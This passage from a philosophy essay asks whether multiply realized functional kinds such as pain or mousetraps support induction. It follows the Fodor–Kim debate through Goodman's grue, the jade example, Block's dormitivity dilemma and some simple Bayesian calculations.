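# Whether Multiply Realized Kinds Support Induction

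## What it takes for a kind to support induction

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. A doctor who has watched a drug bring down fever in two hundred patients expects it to do the same for the next one. Whether she is right depends partly on how she groups her patients, because the next one has to resemble the earlier ones in whatever makes the drug work. Grouping becomes contentious when people group things by what they do, and the members do it by different means. Memory may be such a kind. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, humans have memories in virtue of the hippocampus, and bees in virtue of a very different structure, the mushroom bodies. A psychologist who finds a regularity in human memory then has to decide whether to expect it in bees.

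Jerry Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, held that the special sciences, meaning every science other than fundamental physics, have kinds and laws of their own that do not reduce to those of physics. Philosophers call this claim autonomy. Jaegwon Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, argued from Fodor's own premises that a kind supports no laws if its members differ enough from one another. Much of their disagreement concerns induction, which is easier to judge one prediction at a time than for a whole kind. For any prediction, we can ask what property it concerns, which members of the kind it generalizes from and to, what reason there is to trust it, and how often it comes true. The answers can differ within a single kind. Someone who learns that an unfamiliar animal is a mammal can predict with confidence that its heart has four chambers, but can predict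 almost nothing about its weight.

### Induction from a sample, and "grue"

The standard example is emeralds. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so people expect the next one to be green too. (This is a poor example, because gemologists reserve the name for green stones.) The inference has the form "many Fs have been G and no F has failed to be G, so the next F will be G." In the mid-twentieth century, Nelson Goodman showed that this form alone does not make an inference good.

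Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" shows that two generalizations can fit the same evidence equally well and still conflict about unexamined cases, which are the ones induction is for. An object is grue if someone examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2050 and it is blue. All the emeralds people have examined so far are green, and because people examined them before 2050, they are also grue. The evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" without exception. But if a miner first digs up an emerald in 2051, the first generalization implies that it is green and the second implies that it is blue. Neither generalization implies that any stone changes color.

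A predicate does not fail merely because somebody can write it as a disjunction, that is, as a list joined by "or". One might object to "grue" because its definition mentions a date and joins two unlike conditions with "or", but Goodman showed that "green" can be defined in the same way. Define "bleen" as the mirror image of "grue": an object is bleen if someone examines it before T and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could then define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before T, and bleen if nobody does". So something else about the predicate, or about the things it applies to, has to explain why we trust "green". Goodman pointed to the many past predictions in which people have used the word successfully. Others think that green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not.

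Goodman's term for a predicate that one may extend in this way is "projectible". Kim uses the term for a feature of lawlike generalizations: the observation of Fs that are G can strengthen our credence, or degree of confidence, that the next F will be G. In the notation of probability, "All Fs are G" is projectible when

Pr(next F is G, given that the observed Fs were G) > Pr(next F is G).

Kim contrasts this with generalizations that one can verify only by checking every instance. A man can find out that all the coins in his pockets are copper by taking them out one by one. Each copper coin removes a possible exception, but it gives him no lawlike reason to expect the next to be copper. A geologist's tests on samples of a mineral, by contrast, bear on samples still in the ground. Kim also mentions another usual mark of a law, its support for claims about what would have happened. If this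 pebble had been an emerald, for example, it would have been green. The generalization about the coins supports no such claim, since being in the man's pocket would not have made a coin of another metal copper.

### Functional kinds and their realizers

Some kinds group things by what they are made of. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, everything that is water is H₂O, and everything that is H₂O is water. Other kinds, called functional kinds, group things by the job they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* uses the example of a mousetrap, taken from a 1972 paper by Ned Block and Fodor. One mousetrap has a spring and a metal bar, another is a sheet of strong glue, and a third is a box with a door that opens only inward. They are all mousetraps because they catch mice. The structure or mechanism that does the job in a particular case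 is the realizer, so the spring and bar realize the mousetrap in one case and the glue in another. A functional kind is multiply realized when it has realizers of different sorts. In *Multiple Realizability*, Endicott (2005) uses "multiplicity" for the variation in mechanism and material, and "realizability" for the relation between the kind and whatever makes it up.

Physical variation may not be enough to make a kind multiply realized. A spring trap with a pine base and one with a plastic base are made of different materials, but this hardly affects how they catch mice. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro makes the same point about corkscrews. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, he holds that an aluminum corkscrew and a steel one are not different realizations, because they have too much in common in the respects that matter for pulling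 corks.

Anyone who claims that a regularity holds across different realizers has to establish both that the realizers differ in ways that matter and that they really share a function. This can be hard, as an experiment on ferrets shows. Experimenters redirected the ferrets' optic nerves to the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound, and the ferrets could apparently still see. Some philosophers took this as one function with two quite different realizers. Skeptics, whose replies the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarizes, pointed out that the rewired ferrets saw much worse than ordinary ones and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy distinctive of visual cortex. On that reading, the function was not quite the same, and the realizers were more alike than they first seemed.

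### Reduction by bridge laws

Fodor's target was the account of reduction in Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961). On this account, we reduce one theory to another by deriving the first theory's laws from the second's. The two theories often use different terms, and no one can derive a law about temperature from premises that never mention temperature. So the derivation needs extra statements that connect the terms, which philosophers call bridge laws, though Nagel did not.

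The textbook case is a gas. Let a gas of N molecules, with mean kinetic energy E per molecule, fill a volume V at pressure p. The mechanics of the molecules yields

pV = (2/3)NE,

in which temperature does not appear. The bridge law says that kT = (2/3)E, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Putting kT in place of (2/3)E gives pV = NkT, the familiar gas law. Hold the temperature fixed and it follows that doubling the pressure halves the volume, which experimenters had found long before anyone could explain it by molecules.

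Fodor writes a special-science law that S1 events bring about S2 events as S1 → S2. To reduce it, a physicist needs a physical law P1 → P2 and two bridge laws, S1 ↔ P1 and S2 ↔ P2. The chain then runs from S1 down to P1, across to P2 and back up to S2. On Fodor's reading, the double arrows express connections that hold by law and in both directions, so wherever there is an S1 event there is a P1 event, and vice versa.

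Not everyone accepts that reduction requires this much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Richardson argued in 1979 that Nagel's derivations need only one-way connections, which give a sufficient physical condition for the higher-level state. If so, several different physical states could each be sufficient for the same higher-level state, and multiple realization would not prevent reduction. Temperature is mean kinetic energy in a gas, but according to the same entry it is something else in a solid and something else again in a plasma, and even a vacuum containing no molecules can have a temperature. Physicists still count the reduction as a success for each type of system. Fodor's argument therefore counts most clearly against a single, uniform reduction of each special-science kind.

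### Fodor's argument for autonomy

The argument begins with Fodor's view that the kinds of a science are roughly those that figure in its laws. On this view, not every true description picks out a kind. Many things have at some point been less than three miles from the Eiffel Tower, for example, but no science has a law about them as such. Fodor admits that his account explains one murky notion by another, and that people who disagree about which kinds there are will also disagree about the laws.

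If reductionism is true, each kind that figures in a law of psychology or economics must correspond to a kind that figures in a law of physics. Fodor thinks this is very unlikely, because the special sciences generalize about events whose physical descriptions have nothing interesting in common. For example, one payment may be a string of wampum and another a signature on a check. A bridge law would also have to cover every possible case, not just the actual ones. This is a problem for psychology too, because an automaton might satisfy psychological predicates but no neurological ones, and if one such machine is possible, there could be a great many, made of almost any material.

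What corresponds in physics to a special-science kind S is therefore a heterogeneous disjunction, a list of unlike realizers:

S ↔ P1 or P2 or … or Pn.

Fodor accepts that a true bridge statement of this form may exist, but he denies that its right-hand side is a physical kind, because it appears in no physical law. A statement is lawlike only if it connects kinds, so the bridge statement is not a law, and the kinds of psychology and economics are not reduced to those of physics.

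None of this requires anything nonphysical. Fodor holds that every particular event in the special sciences is a physical event, which he calls token physicalism. (Tokens are particular instances and types are the sorts to which they belong, so the string "1 1 2" has three tokens of two types.) Each payment is a physical event, even though no physical type matches all payments.

His account also explains why laws outside physics have exceptions. Each realizer of S1 normally leads, by its own physical law, to some realizer of S2. If a particular S1 event has a realizer that doesn't, the law linking S1 to S2 fails even though every physical law holds. A regularity across realizers can therefore be real but have exceptions, and one has to examine the realizers to find out where they occur.

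The weak point in Fodor's argument is the step from "disjunction" to "not a kind". Fodor knows that this step needs defending. If P1 brings about Q1 and P2 brings about Q2, then P1-or-P2 brings about Q1-or-Q2, and that seems to be a law too. He replies that it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat, but not a law that sunlight-on-green-plants-or-friction causes carbohydrates-or-heat. Most readers will agree, but the example does not explain what is wrong with the combined statement. Fodor's further reason for rejecting it is that if it were a law, he could no longer define kinds by the laws they figure in.

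Kim objects that calling a disjunction "wildly disjunctive" names a problem without explaining it. The reasoning may also be circular, since the disjunction is not a kind because it appears in no law, and the statement is not a law because it contains a non-kind. Breaking the circle requires a reason that assumes neither claim. Fodor's own example suggests one. A botanist could watch a million leaves make carbohydrates without learning anything about friction. If the problem with a heterogeneous disjunction is that evidence about one disjunct is no evidence about the others, then the disjunction is not projectible, and Kim can ask why the special-science kind, which has exactly the same members, does not have the same problem.

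Near the end of his paper, Fodor describes the reductionist as believing that things of different physical kinds can have no projectible descriptions in common, and he asks why anyone should believe that. Any two objects share indefinitely many properties, and some of these might support laws. The question is fair, but this possibility does not show that any particular functional kind supports laws.

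### New members and new realizers

The phrase "the next F" in Kim's definition of projectibility can cover two different predictions. Suppose someone has tested a thousand spring traps and found that 95 percent still worked after a month in a dusty shed. If she predicts how another spring trap will do, she is making an induction within a realizer, because the new trap is a new member of the kind but has a mechanism she has already sampled. If she predicts how a glue trap will do, though she has never tested one, she is making an induction across realizers. Her thousand trials are very little help with this second prediction, because dust ruins glue.

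The two predictions are easy to confuse because a mixed sample can hide the difference. Suppose nine in ten traps on the market are spring traps, and before any tests she gave every trap an even chance of surviving the shed. After the tests her credence is 0.95 for a spring trap and still 0.5 for a glue trap. For a trap drawn at random from the market it is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.9. Her confidence about "the next mousetrap" has risen, so the kind meets the definition as worded. But the whole rise comes from the chance that the next trap has a spring. If she learns that it is a glue trap, her credence drops back to 0.5. A kind can therefore look projectible in a population where one realizer predominates, and stop looking projectible when the mix changes.

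Induction across realizers can work, but it needs its own justification. One possible justification is a cause outside the members of the kind. Mice tend to run along walls, so a mousetrap against a wall catches more of them than one in the middle of the floor. This should hold for spring, glue and box traps alike because it depends on how mice behave. Another justification is a varied sample. If spring, glue and box traps all share some property, that is some reason to expect it in a fourth design. The number of designs in the sample matters far more than the number of traps, so a thousand spring traps provide little more evidence than one. The prediction must also go beyond the definition of the kind. Predicting that the fourth design will catch mice does not, because nobody would call it a mousetrap if it didn't.

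It is often unclear whether a scientist is generalizing within one realizer of a kind or across several. Neuroscientists study the visual system of macaques to learn about human vision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this practice assumes some continuity of mechanism between the species, so the neuroscientists are assuming that the realizer is the same, or nearly so. Kim similarly observes that people look for the neural basis of a mental state in humans generally because they believe that human brains do not differ hugely in how they realize it. Either assumption could turn out false, in which case the researchers would have been generalizing across realizers while appearing to generalize within one.

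The distinction matters for arguments from human or animal behavior to AI systems. Kim would not expect a psychological law to hold for Martians with differently wired brains just because it holds for humans, and the same caution applies to a neural network running on silicon chips. Even a large body of evidence about people may cover only one sort of realizer. To extend a conclusion to an AI system, one needs some reason to think that its mechanism is similar in the relevant respect, or that whatever produces the regularity in people also acts on the AI system.

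## Jade and the argument that a mixed kind supports no laws

"Jade" is the name of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. They have different molecular structures, but both are tough, often green and good for carving, and people long took them for one kind of stone. Kim uses jade as his model of a kind whose members are too different to support a law. Jade is not quite a functional kind, since a stone does not have to perform any function to count as jade. But jadeite and nephrite correspond to the realizers in his argument, and he thinks that whatever we conclude about them applies to pain and every other multiply realized kind.

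### Green jadeite and unexamined nephrite

Suppose that people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found every one green. "Jade is green" looks like a well-confirmed law. Then they learn that all the pieces were jadeite and that nobody has ever checked the color of a piece of nephrite. Each stone is still green jade, and so still a positive instance of the generalization, but we would no longer consider the generalization well confirmed. Kim concludes that "jade is green" is a conjunction of two claims, "jadeite is green" and "nephrite is green", rather than a single law. The stones are strong evidence for the first claim and no evidence for the second.

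Kim denies that "jade is green" is a law solely because he thinks it is not projectible. He accepts that it might have the other mark of a law, support for claims about what would have happened, since both minerals may be green as a matter of law.

Color is an awkward property for this example, because people decide what to call jade partly by looking at it. Block (1996) points out in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* that his dictionary describes jade mainly by its appearance, as a pale green or white stone for carving and jewelry. A mineral that never came in those colors would probably not have been called jade, so we know something about the color of nephrite before we look at any. Density avoids this problem. Jadeite has a density of about 3.3 grams per cubic centimeter and nephrite about 3.0, and gemologists use the difference to tell them apart. Someone who had measured the density of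 a million pieces of jadeite and nothing else would confidently predict the wrong density for the next piece of jade if it was nephrite.

### Cheap confirmation

Kim also argues more generally that allowing projection over any disjunction we like leads to absurdity. This argument doesn't depend on facts about stones.

1. Many observed Fs were G, and these observations confirm the law "all Fs are G".
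2. Every F is also an F-or-H, whatever H may be. If disjunctions are projectible, the same observations confirm "everything that is F or H is G".
3. That statement implies "all Hs are G".
4. Whatever a well-confirmed statement implies is itself well confirmed. So "all Hs are G" is well confirmed, although nobody has looked at a single H.

Block's medical version supposes that doctors have recorded 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis whose symptoms improved when they took ibuprofen, and no contrary cases. Each patient has arthritis, so each also has arthritis or lupus, where lupus is an arbitrary choice of second disease. If "has arthritis or lupus" is projectible, the records confirm that ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis or lupus, and therefore that it helps everyone with lupus, even though the records contain no information about lupus.

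In the fourth step, Kim and Block require a statement to be well confirmed before its consequences inherit any support. Without this requirement, evidence for a statement would be evidence for everything the statement implies, which leads to absurd results. For example, a theory that predicts an eclipse gains support when the eclipse happens. The theory combined with "there is a teapot orbiting Mars" also predicts the eclipse, so the combination would gain support too. Because the combination implies that there is a teapot, the eclipse would be evidence for the teapot. Philosophers call this the tacking paradox.

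Some invented numbers show why that qualification works. Suppose our credence that all jadeite is green is 0.2, our credence that all nephrite is green is also 0.2, and the color of one has no bearing on the color of the other. Our credence that all jade is green is then 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. After we examine a great many green pieces of jadeite, our credence about jadeite rises to 0.95, and our credence about jade rises to 0.95 × 0.2, or 0.19. This is almost five times what it was, but our credence about nephrite has not changed. Further pieces of jadeite could never raise the credence about jade above 0.2, since two claims together are never more probable than either of them alone. Like the copper coins from the man's pocket, the green jadeite supports "jade is green" only by removing some of the ways in which it could be false. It supports only the part about jadeite, and Block's diagnosis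 is that we should count a generalization as confirmed only when the evidence bears on all of it.

The logic seems right to me, but the argument establishes less than Kim needs. It rules out a general license to project over disjunctions, for any F and any H, though some particular disjunctions may still be projectible. Block's own example is a borderline case, because doctors do give ibuprofen and similar drugs for joint pain in lupus. Arthritis and lupus both inflame the joints and ibuprofen reduces inflammation, so a doctor who knew this in advance would have had some reason to expect the arthritis records to be relevant, unlike someone who picked lupus at random from a list of diseases.

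### African emeralds

Kim considers the objection that any kind can be split in two, not just jade. Every emerald is either African or non-African, so "all emeralds are green" is equivalent to "all African emeralds are green and all non-African emeralds are green." If splitting jade into two minerals shows that it supports no laws, splitting emeralds by continent should show the same about emeralds.

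Kim replies that there is nothing wrong with a disjunctive predicate as such, since any property can be expressed with an "or", as Goodman's redefinition of "green" showed. He objects to disjunctions whose disjuncts don't resemble each other in the way that members of a single kind should. Joining properties with "and" never causes this problem, because things that are both round and red are alike in shape and color, whereas things that are round or red may share neither. So even if F and H are both legitimate properties, F-or-H may not be. Kim says that African emeralds and other emeralds are similar enough for "emerald" to be a single kind, but jadeite and nephrite are not similar enough for "jade" to be one.

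This reply is weak because it needs a standard of similarity. In a footnote, Kim defines two kinds as heterogeneous if and only if their disjunction is not a kind. That is harmless as a definition, but it cannot explain why jade isn't a kind, since we would need to know that already to apply it. Kim had accused Fodor of this sort of circular reasoning.

A better answer appears a page later, when Kim asks why it matters that jadeite and nephrite are different chemical kinds. He says that a mineral's microscopic structure determines and explains many of its important properties, so sorting minerals by structure helps us predict the rest. The continent a stone comes from has no such role. This gives a reason to treat the two cases differently whether or not anyone calls jade a kind. Because the reason rests on geologists' findings about minerals, Kim's argument needs the qualification he adds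 when he writes that African and other emeralds are similar "at least, that is what we believe". If geologists discovered that emeralds from different continents got their color in unrelated ways, African emeralds would become a worse guide to the others.

Even in Kim's model case, whether jade is projectible also depends on which property we want to predict. A mineral's structure affects its density, hardness and melting point but has little to do with what a dealer will charge for a bracelet. Buyers who can't tell the two minerals apart might well pay the same for both, and in that market the price of jadeite would be a good guide to the price of nephrite.

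### The dilemma

Kim then uses his conclusion about disjunctions to argue against the autonomy of the special sciences. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, who brought multiple realization into the philosophy of mind, had noticed that one could identify pain with the disjunction of everything that realizes it, and wrote that this "does not have to be taken seriously". Fodor also dismissed the idea, arguing that the disjunction appears in no physical law. Kim takes it seriously because whatever is wrong with the disjunction may also be wrong with the functional kind.

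Block illustrates the point with "dormitivity", the property that a substance has if it makes the people who take it sleep. Many substances have it. To keep things simple, pretend that only two could: secobarbital, which is a barbiturate, and diazepam, which most people know as Valium. Then anything dormitive is secobarbital or diazepam, and anything that is secobarbital or diazepam is dormitive, and the laws of nature guarantee this. Either both descriptions are projectible or neither is, since they apply to exactly the same things in every situation that the laws of nature allow. Each possibility is bad for Fodor:

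- If both are projectible, the list of drugs is as good a kind as dormitivity. A bridge law can then connect the two, and Fodor has lost his reason for denying that dormitivity reduces to chemistry.
- If neither is projectible, dormitivity does not reduce to chemistry, but there are no laws about dormitive substances as such for a separate science to discover. There are only laws about secobarbital and laws about diazepam.

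Fodor needs a functional kind to be projectible while its list of realizers is not, and Kim denies that both can be true. He adds that on the usual functionalist account, a functional property is the property of having some property that does a certain job. If P1, P2 and P3 are the properties that do the job, then having the functional property is the same as having P1, P2 or P3, and giving that list a single name does not make its members more alike.

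Philosophers call the attempt to reduce a functional kind to its list of realizers the "disjunctive move". Jaworski writes in *Multiple-Realizability, Explanation and the Disjunctive Move* that opponents of reduction are very confident that the move fails, but that their arguments are often unsatisfactory. Block examines several of these arguments and agrees.

One such argument is that no law can contain a heterogeneous disjunction, so no functional kind can be lawfully equivalent to one. Block replies that Kim needs the equivalence only to follow from the laws, even if it isn't a law. If it is a law that metals expand when heated, then the laws guarantee that every metal either expands when heated or is made of green cheese. No possible metal violates that generalization, though nobody would call it a law. Another argument is that the list of realizers might be infinite. Block answers that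 the universe may be finite, so we don't know that the list is infinite, and that nobody has explained why an infinite list would be useless for reduction. Kim says his own argument doesn't depend on the length of the list.

A better objection is that someone can have good evidence about dormitive substances without knowing which drugs are dormitive. She could then reasonably make a prediction about the next dormitive substance without making the same prediction about the next sample of "secobarbital or diazepam", even though the two descriptions are equivalent. Block concludes that Kim needs a notion of objective projectibility, according to which evidence supports a prediction equally under any equivalent description, whether or not anyone has noticed the equivalence. He grants Kim this notion for the sake of argument. The concession is important because people ordinarily make inductions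 with limited knowledge, so they can have reason to make a prediction under one description but not the other.

Fodor also defended his view by saying that we can't always swap equivalent terms after "it is a law that…", just as someone can believe that Mark Twain was funny without believing that Samuel Clemens was. Kim replies that this only identifies the problem, because Fodor would still have to explain why a law about dormitive substances stops being a law when we replace "dormitive substances" with a list of them.

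### Which way the equivalence points

Even if pain and the disjunction of its realizers must be either both projectible or both unprojectible, we still need to determine which. Kim admits that one could start from the projectibility of pain and infer that the disjunction is projectible too. He finds it more compelling to start from the unprojectibility of the disjunction and infer that pain is unprojectible, because regularities among mental states hold only in virtue of regularities among the physical states that realize them. If the realizers have nothing relevant in common, he says, it would be surprising if the states they realize did. He also reaches this conclusion by a separate argument from the causal powers of realizers.

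Block introduces secobarbital and diazepam as chemically different substances that cause sleep in different ways, and from Kim's point of view it follows that evidence about one is not evidence about the other. This is sensible for cancer. If every dormitive sample so far caused cancer, but every sample was secobarbital, we should not expect diazepam to cause cancer. But pharmacology textbooks say that both drugs strengthen the effect of GABA, a chemical that quiets nerve cells, by attaching to different places on the same type of receptor. So if people who have taken secobarbital for months need larger doses of it, a doctor has some reason to expect that they will also need more diazepam. Her prediction is based on a similarity that comparing the drugs' molecules wouldn't reveal.

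Even learning that one sleeping pill causes cancer gives us very slightly more reason to suspect others, as long as we can't rule out that artificially induced sleep is itself carcinogenic. Block raises this possibility, though we have no particular reason to believe it.

Rigidity is a case from physics in which such a common factor is certain. Block reports that the philosopher Hartry Field suggested it as a counterexample to Kim. The parts of a rigid body stay at constant distances from each other, but different forces keep them there in different materials. Ice, for example, has a crystal structure and glass does not. Some laws still apply to rigid bodies in general. A solid, uniform disc that rolls down a slope without slipping accelerates at two-thirds of the rate of a block that slides down without friction, whether the disc is steel, ice or glass. Experiments on steel discs would therefore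 be excellent evidence about glass ones.

Block thinks Kim can answer this. Laws like these concern ideal rigidity, which is purely geometrical, and Block says ice and glass have that property rather than realize it. Real rigidity, which depends on forces, is multiply realized, but any laws about it would concern the conditions under which it breaks down, and those differ between materials. This may save Kim's claim about multiply realized kinds, but it hardly matters to someone who wants to predict how the glass disc will roll. She knows that the prediction depends only on the disc's shape and distribution of mass, and that the material doesn't affect either. The steel discs wouldn't help her predict how the glass one will shatter.

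Block also questions whether a property is ever projectible on its own. Following Donald Davidson, he points out that even "grue" is projectible when applied to the right things. Suppose an "emerire" is either an emerald examined before 2050 or a sapphire not examined before then. If emeralds are green and sapphires are blue, then emerires examined before 2050 are green and the rest are blue, so all emerires are grue. Arguably we can project that generalization from observed emerires to unobserved ones, although neither of its terms looks fit for induction. If so, whole hypotheses are projectible rather than kinds by themselves, and Kim's requirement that a functional kind and its list be "both projectible or neither" has to hold separately for each thing we might predict.

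### Fodor's oaks and the open list

Fodor answered Kim in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years* (1997). According to Livi's *Fodor, Kim e l'autonomia delle scienze cognitive* (2021), Fodor made two main points about jade.

Fodor points out that a bad sample can mislead us about a good kind. If a botanist takes all her oak specimens from one small part of a hillside, her results may well fail to hold for oaks in general, but nobody would conclude that oak is not a kind. Likewise, if all our jade samples turned out to be jadeite, we might conclude only that we should have collected some nephrite.

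I think Fodor is right that the discovery about the records doesn't by itself show that jade isn't a kind. But the botanist's case differs from the jade case. Whether the hillside matters depends on what she measured. If she measured height, poor soil might have stunted every tree. If she looked at whether the trees grow from acorns, the hillside wouldn't matter, because we know that oaks everywhere reproduce in the same way. For most properties of jade we might measure, we have no similar reason to generalize from jadeite to all jade. The cases also differ in what a better sample would show. The botanist could learn about hills she had never visited by sampling oaks from other hills, whereas a geologist who sampled nephrite would learn only about nephrite, unless the two minerals had something in common.

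Fodor also argues that jade and pain are different sorts of kind. He calls jade a disjunctive property and pain a disjunctively realized one. We define jade by listing minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so nothing else could be jade in any possible world. A material made from molten glass that looked and behaved exactly like jade but had a different molecular structure would not be jade, just as a liquid that resembled water but wasn't H₂O would not be water. The list of realizers of pain is open because we define pain by a functional description, so an alien in a state that fits the description would be in pain whatever its body was made of. A functionalist can therefore deny that there are laws about jade as such while holding that there may be laws about pain.

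Block answers Fodor's point in the same volume. He is not sure that the list of types of jade is closed. If miners found a new stone with all the superficial properties of jade, we might decide to count it as a third type, and glass may fail to qualify only because it isn't a stone or because people have always classified it as something else. More importantly, he thinks an open list helps Kim. If jadeite is a poor guide to nephrite, which geologists can at least examine, then the known realizers of pain are likely to be an even poorer guide to realizers that nobody has seen or described.

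A geologist who wants to know whether jade is green can look at some jadeite and some nephrite and stop there, because jade has no other realizers. Someone who wants to know whether pain causes anxiety can't check every realizer, because however many species she studies, there might be another creature with another mechanism. Unlike the geologist, she needs induction across realizers, the sort that Kim finds suspect.

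Fodor's position has some support, though, because a new member of an open list has to fit the functional description, whereas the entries on a closed list might have been put together for no reason. This requirement helps induction only if having the function tends to bring other properties with it. Dormitive substances, for example, must all affect the brain somehow, so we can expect any new one to get into the brain or to act on something that does, but we can't expect it to be white or cheap. The distinction between open and closed lists does not settle which functional kinds support induction in this way.

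The philosopher Louise Antony takes Fodor's distinction further. According to Livi, Antony thinks that whether something is jade depends on whether it is jadeite or nephrite, but whether a creature is in pain does not depend on which neural state it has. We can recognize pain by its functional role without knowing anything about neurons. For Antony, real properties differ from made-up ones because they support successful predictions, so when a functional predicate turns out to be projectible, we have good evidence that it picks out something real. This is a reasonable way to argue from known successes, but it doesn't tell us whether to expect success in an untried case.

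Fodor took the success of the special sciences as evidence that regularities hold across such different realizers, but he called the explanation a mystery and asked "why is there anything except physics?" Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, reads him as asking how other sciences can have autonomous laws if physics is complete, and as wavering between treating autonomy as a fact about what we can know and as a fact about the world. Kim would say that the evidence is weaker than Fodor thinks. Psychologists mostly study human beings, who probably have similar brains, so their successes do not prove that their laws hold more widely.

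### Disjunctions with something in common

Some philosophers accept that functional properties are disjunctive and deny that this is a defect. Lenny Clapp argued in 2001 that some disjunctive properties are genuine, namely those whose disjuncts share causal powers. *The Subset View of Realization* lists him among the defenders of the "subset view", according to which a functional property's causal powers are a subset of the powers of each of its realizers. Antony holds a similar view about pain, identifying its powers with those that all its realizers share.

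On the subset view, the effects that go with being either secobarbital or diazepam are those the two drugs share, such as drowsiness and, at high doses, slower breathing. A doctor can generalize about these effects from one drug to the other, but some effects belong to only one drug. Flumazenil reverses the sedation caused by diazepam but not by secobarbital, because it blocks the place on the receptor where diazepam attaches. A doctor who had seen it revive a hundred people after diazepam overdoses would be making a dangerous mistake if she relied on it for a secobarbital overdose.

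The subset view explains how a disjunction could have laws of its own, which Fodor left mysterious. But it doesn't separate good kinds from bad ones very well, because almost any two things share some powers. A brick and a frozen turkey can both break a window, but that is no reason to expect anything else we learn about bricks to be true of turkeys. We also usually find out which powers things share by testing them, so someone who has tested only jadeite does not yet know what it shares with nephrite. If the list of realizers is open, the next one might lack a power that all the earlier ones shared, unless the functional description requires it. Clapp's proposal therefore explains well why induction across realizers succeeds when it does, but we still have to find out whether a given property is shared.

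### How much jadeite can tell us about nephrite

Kim says that the green samples of jadeite have nothing to do with nephrite. Block thinks that a million of them would give us a little reason to expect the first sample of nephrite to be green. Both minerals look enough like jade for people to have given them that name, there are probably only a limited number of ways for a stone to look like that, and any real resemblance between two things makes another slightly more likely. He agrees with Kim that we have little reason to expect deep similarities.

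We can put both positions into one formula. Suppose for simplicity that each mineral has only one color, and that there are two possibilities. Either a single common factor fixes the color of both minerals, in which case nephrite has whatever color jadeite has, or the two colors are independent. Let *r* be our credence that there is a common factor. Let *b* be the base rate of green, meaning the credence we would have that a mineral is green if we knew nothing about its relation to jadeite. After we find that jadeite is green, our credence that nephrite is green should be

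r × 1 + (1 − r) × b = r + (1 − r)b.

The first term covers the case where there is a common factor, which would make nephrite certain to be green. The second covers the case where there isn't one, and nephrite's probability of being green is just the base rate. Finding that jadeite is green does not change *r*, because green was equally likely with or without a common factor.

In this invented example, *b* is 0.1. If we think a common factor is very unlikely and set *r* at 0.05, our credence in green nephrite rises from 0.1 to 0.145. If *r* is 0.5, it rises to 0.55. If *r* is 0, it stays at 0.1, as Kim's description of the case implies. For African and other emeralds, *r* is close to 1, because we are nearly certain that whatever makes one sort green also makes the other green. With *r* at 0.99, finding that African emeralds are green would raise our credence that the others are green to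 0.991.

Any value of *r* above 0 satisfies Kim's definition of projectibility, so by that definition jade is projectible for color as long as we can't rule out a common factor. Block is therefore technically right, but if *r* is small, Kim is right for practical purposes, because a rise in probability from 0.1 to 0.145 is too small to rely on much. The disagreement is easier to follow if we ask how large the rise is instead of whether there is one.

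The formula does not include the number of samples. Once we are sure that jadeite is green, another million pieces of it won't change our credence that nephrite is green. Green jadeite raises that credence by r(1 − b), so a high credence can also mislead us about how much the jadeite contributed. Suppose we set *b* at 0.5, on the ground that people wouldn't have called nephrite jade if it were purple with orange spots. If *r* is 0.05, learning that jadeite is green raises our credence only from 0.5 to 0.525.

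Finding that a different mineral is also green raises *r*, although finding millions of green pieces of jadeite does not. Suppose again that *b* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.05, and that the first piece of nephrite turns out to be green. This was certain if there is a common factor and had a probability of only 0.1 if there isn't, so by Bayes' theorem our credence in a common factor rises to 0.05/0.145, or about 0.34. Suppose miners then find a third mineral that counts as jade, and assume that the factor, if it exists, fixes the color of every sort of jade. Our credence that the first piece of the third mineral is green should be about 0.41. If it is green, *r* rises to about 0.84, and our credence that a fourth mineral is green should be about 0.86.

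This is the best case for generalizing over an open list, and it depends on the assumption about the third and fourth minerals. A factor might fix the color of every sort of jade we have seen but have no effect on the next one. If we aren't sure that a new realizer is affected by the factor, we have to lower *r* for it, and the earlier successes are weaker evidence about it. Kim's worry about Martians is of this kind.

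Information about mechanisms can also change *r* without any new observations of color. If a mineralogist showed that one trace element colors both minerals, and that the same deposits supply it to both, *r* would rise before anyone had looked at a piece of nephrite. If she showed that the two minerals got their color from unrelated sources, *r* would fall towards 0. Kim's example seems persuasive because he tells us that the two minerals have dissimilar structures and mentions nothing that might connect their colors, so we set *r* very low. The argument is then correct about jade. Whether it is correct about a functional kind depends on what we know about a common factor for that kind and the property we want to predict. We can't learn this just from the fact that the kind has several realizers.

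## Pain in humans and in other creatures

Kim illustrates his view of psychology with a possible law that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. He says that even many confirmations of this law in humans would give us no reason to expect such pains to cause anxiety in his imagined Martians, who feel pain but have differently wired brains. Similarly, finding that samples of jadeite are green gives us no reason to expect nephrite to be green.

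The example works only if we can tell that a Martian is in pain without first finding out whether pain makes it anxious. Kim notes in passing that this requirement is awkward for philosophers who define each mental state by its place in a complete psychological theory. By their definition, a Martian shares a state with us only if the same complete theory is true of both. A Martian that stayed calm through any number of random injuries could not be in pain, so the law would hold for every creature in pain and predict nothing. A less demanding definition avoids this problem by counting a state as pain if injury causes it and it makes the creature try to stop the injury. We can then investigate whether the state also causes anxiety in any creature that meets the definition.

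### One kind for each realizer

The jade example is about evidence. Kim has a separate argument about causal powers, meaning what a thing can bring about. He assumes that scientists put things in the same kind insofar as their causal powers are similar, and that each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it.

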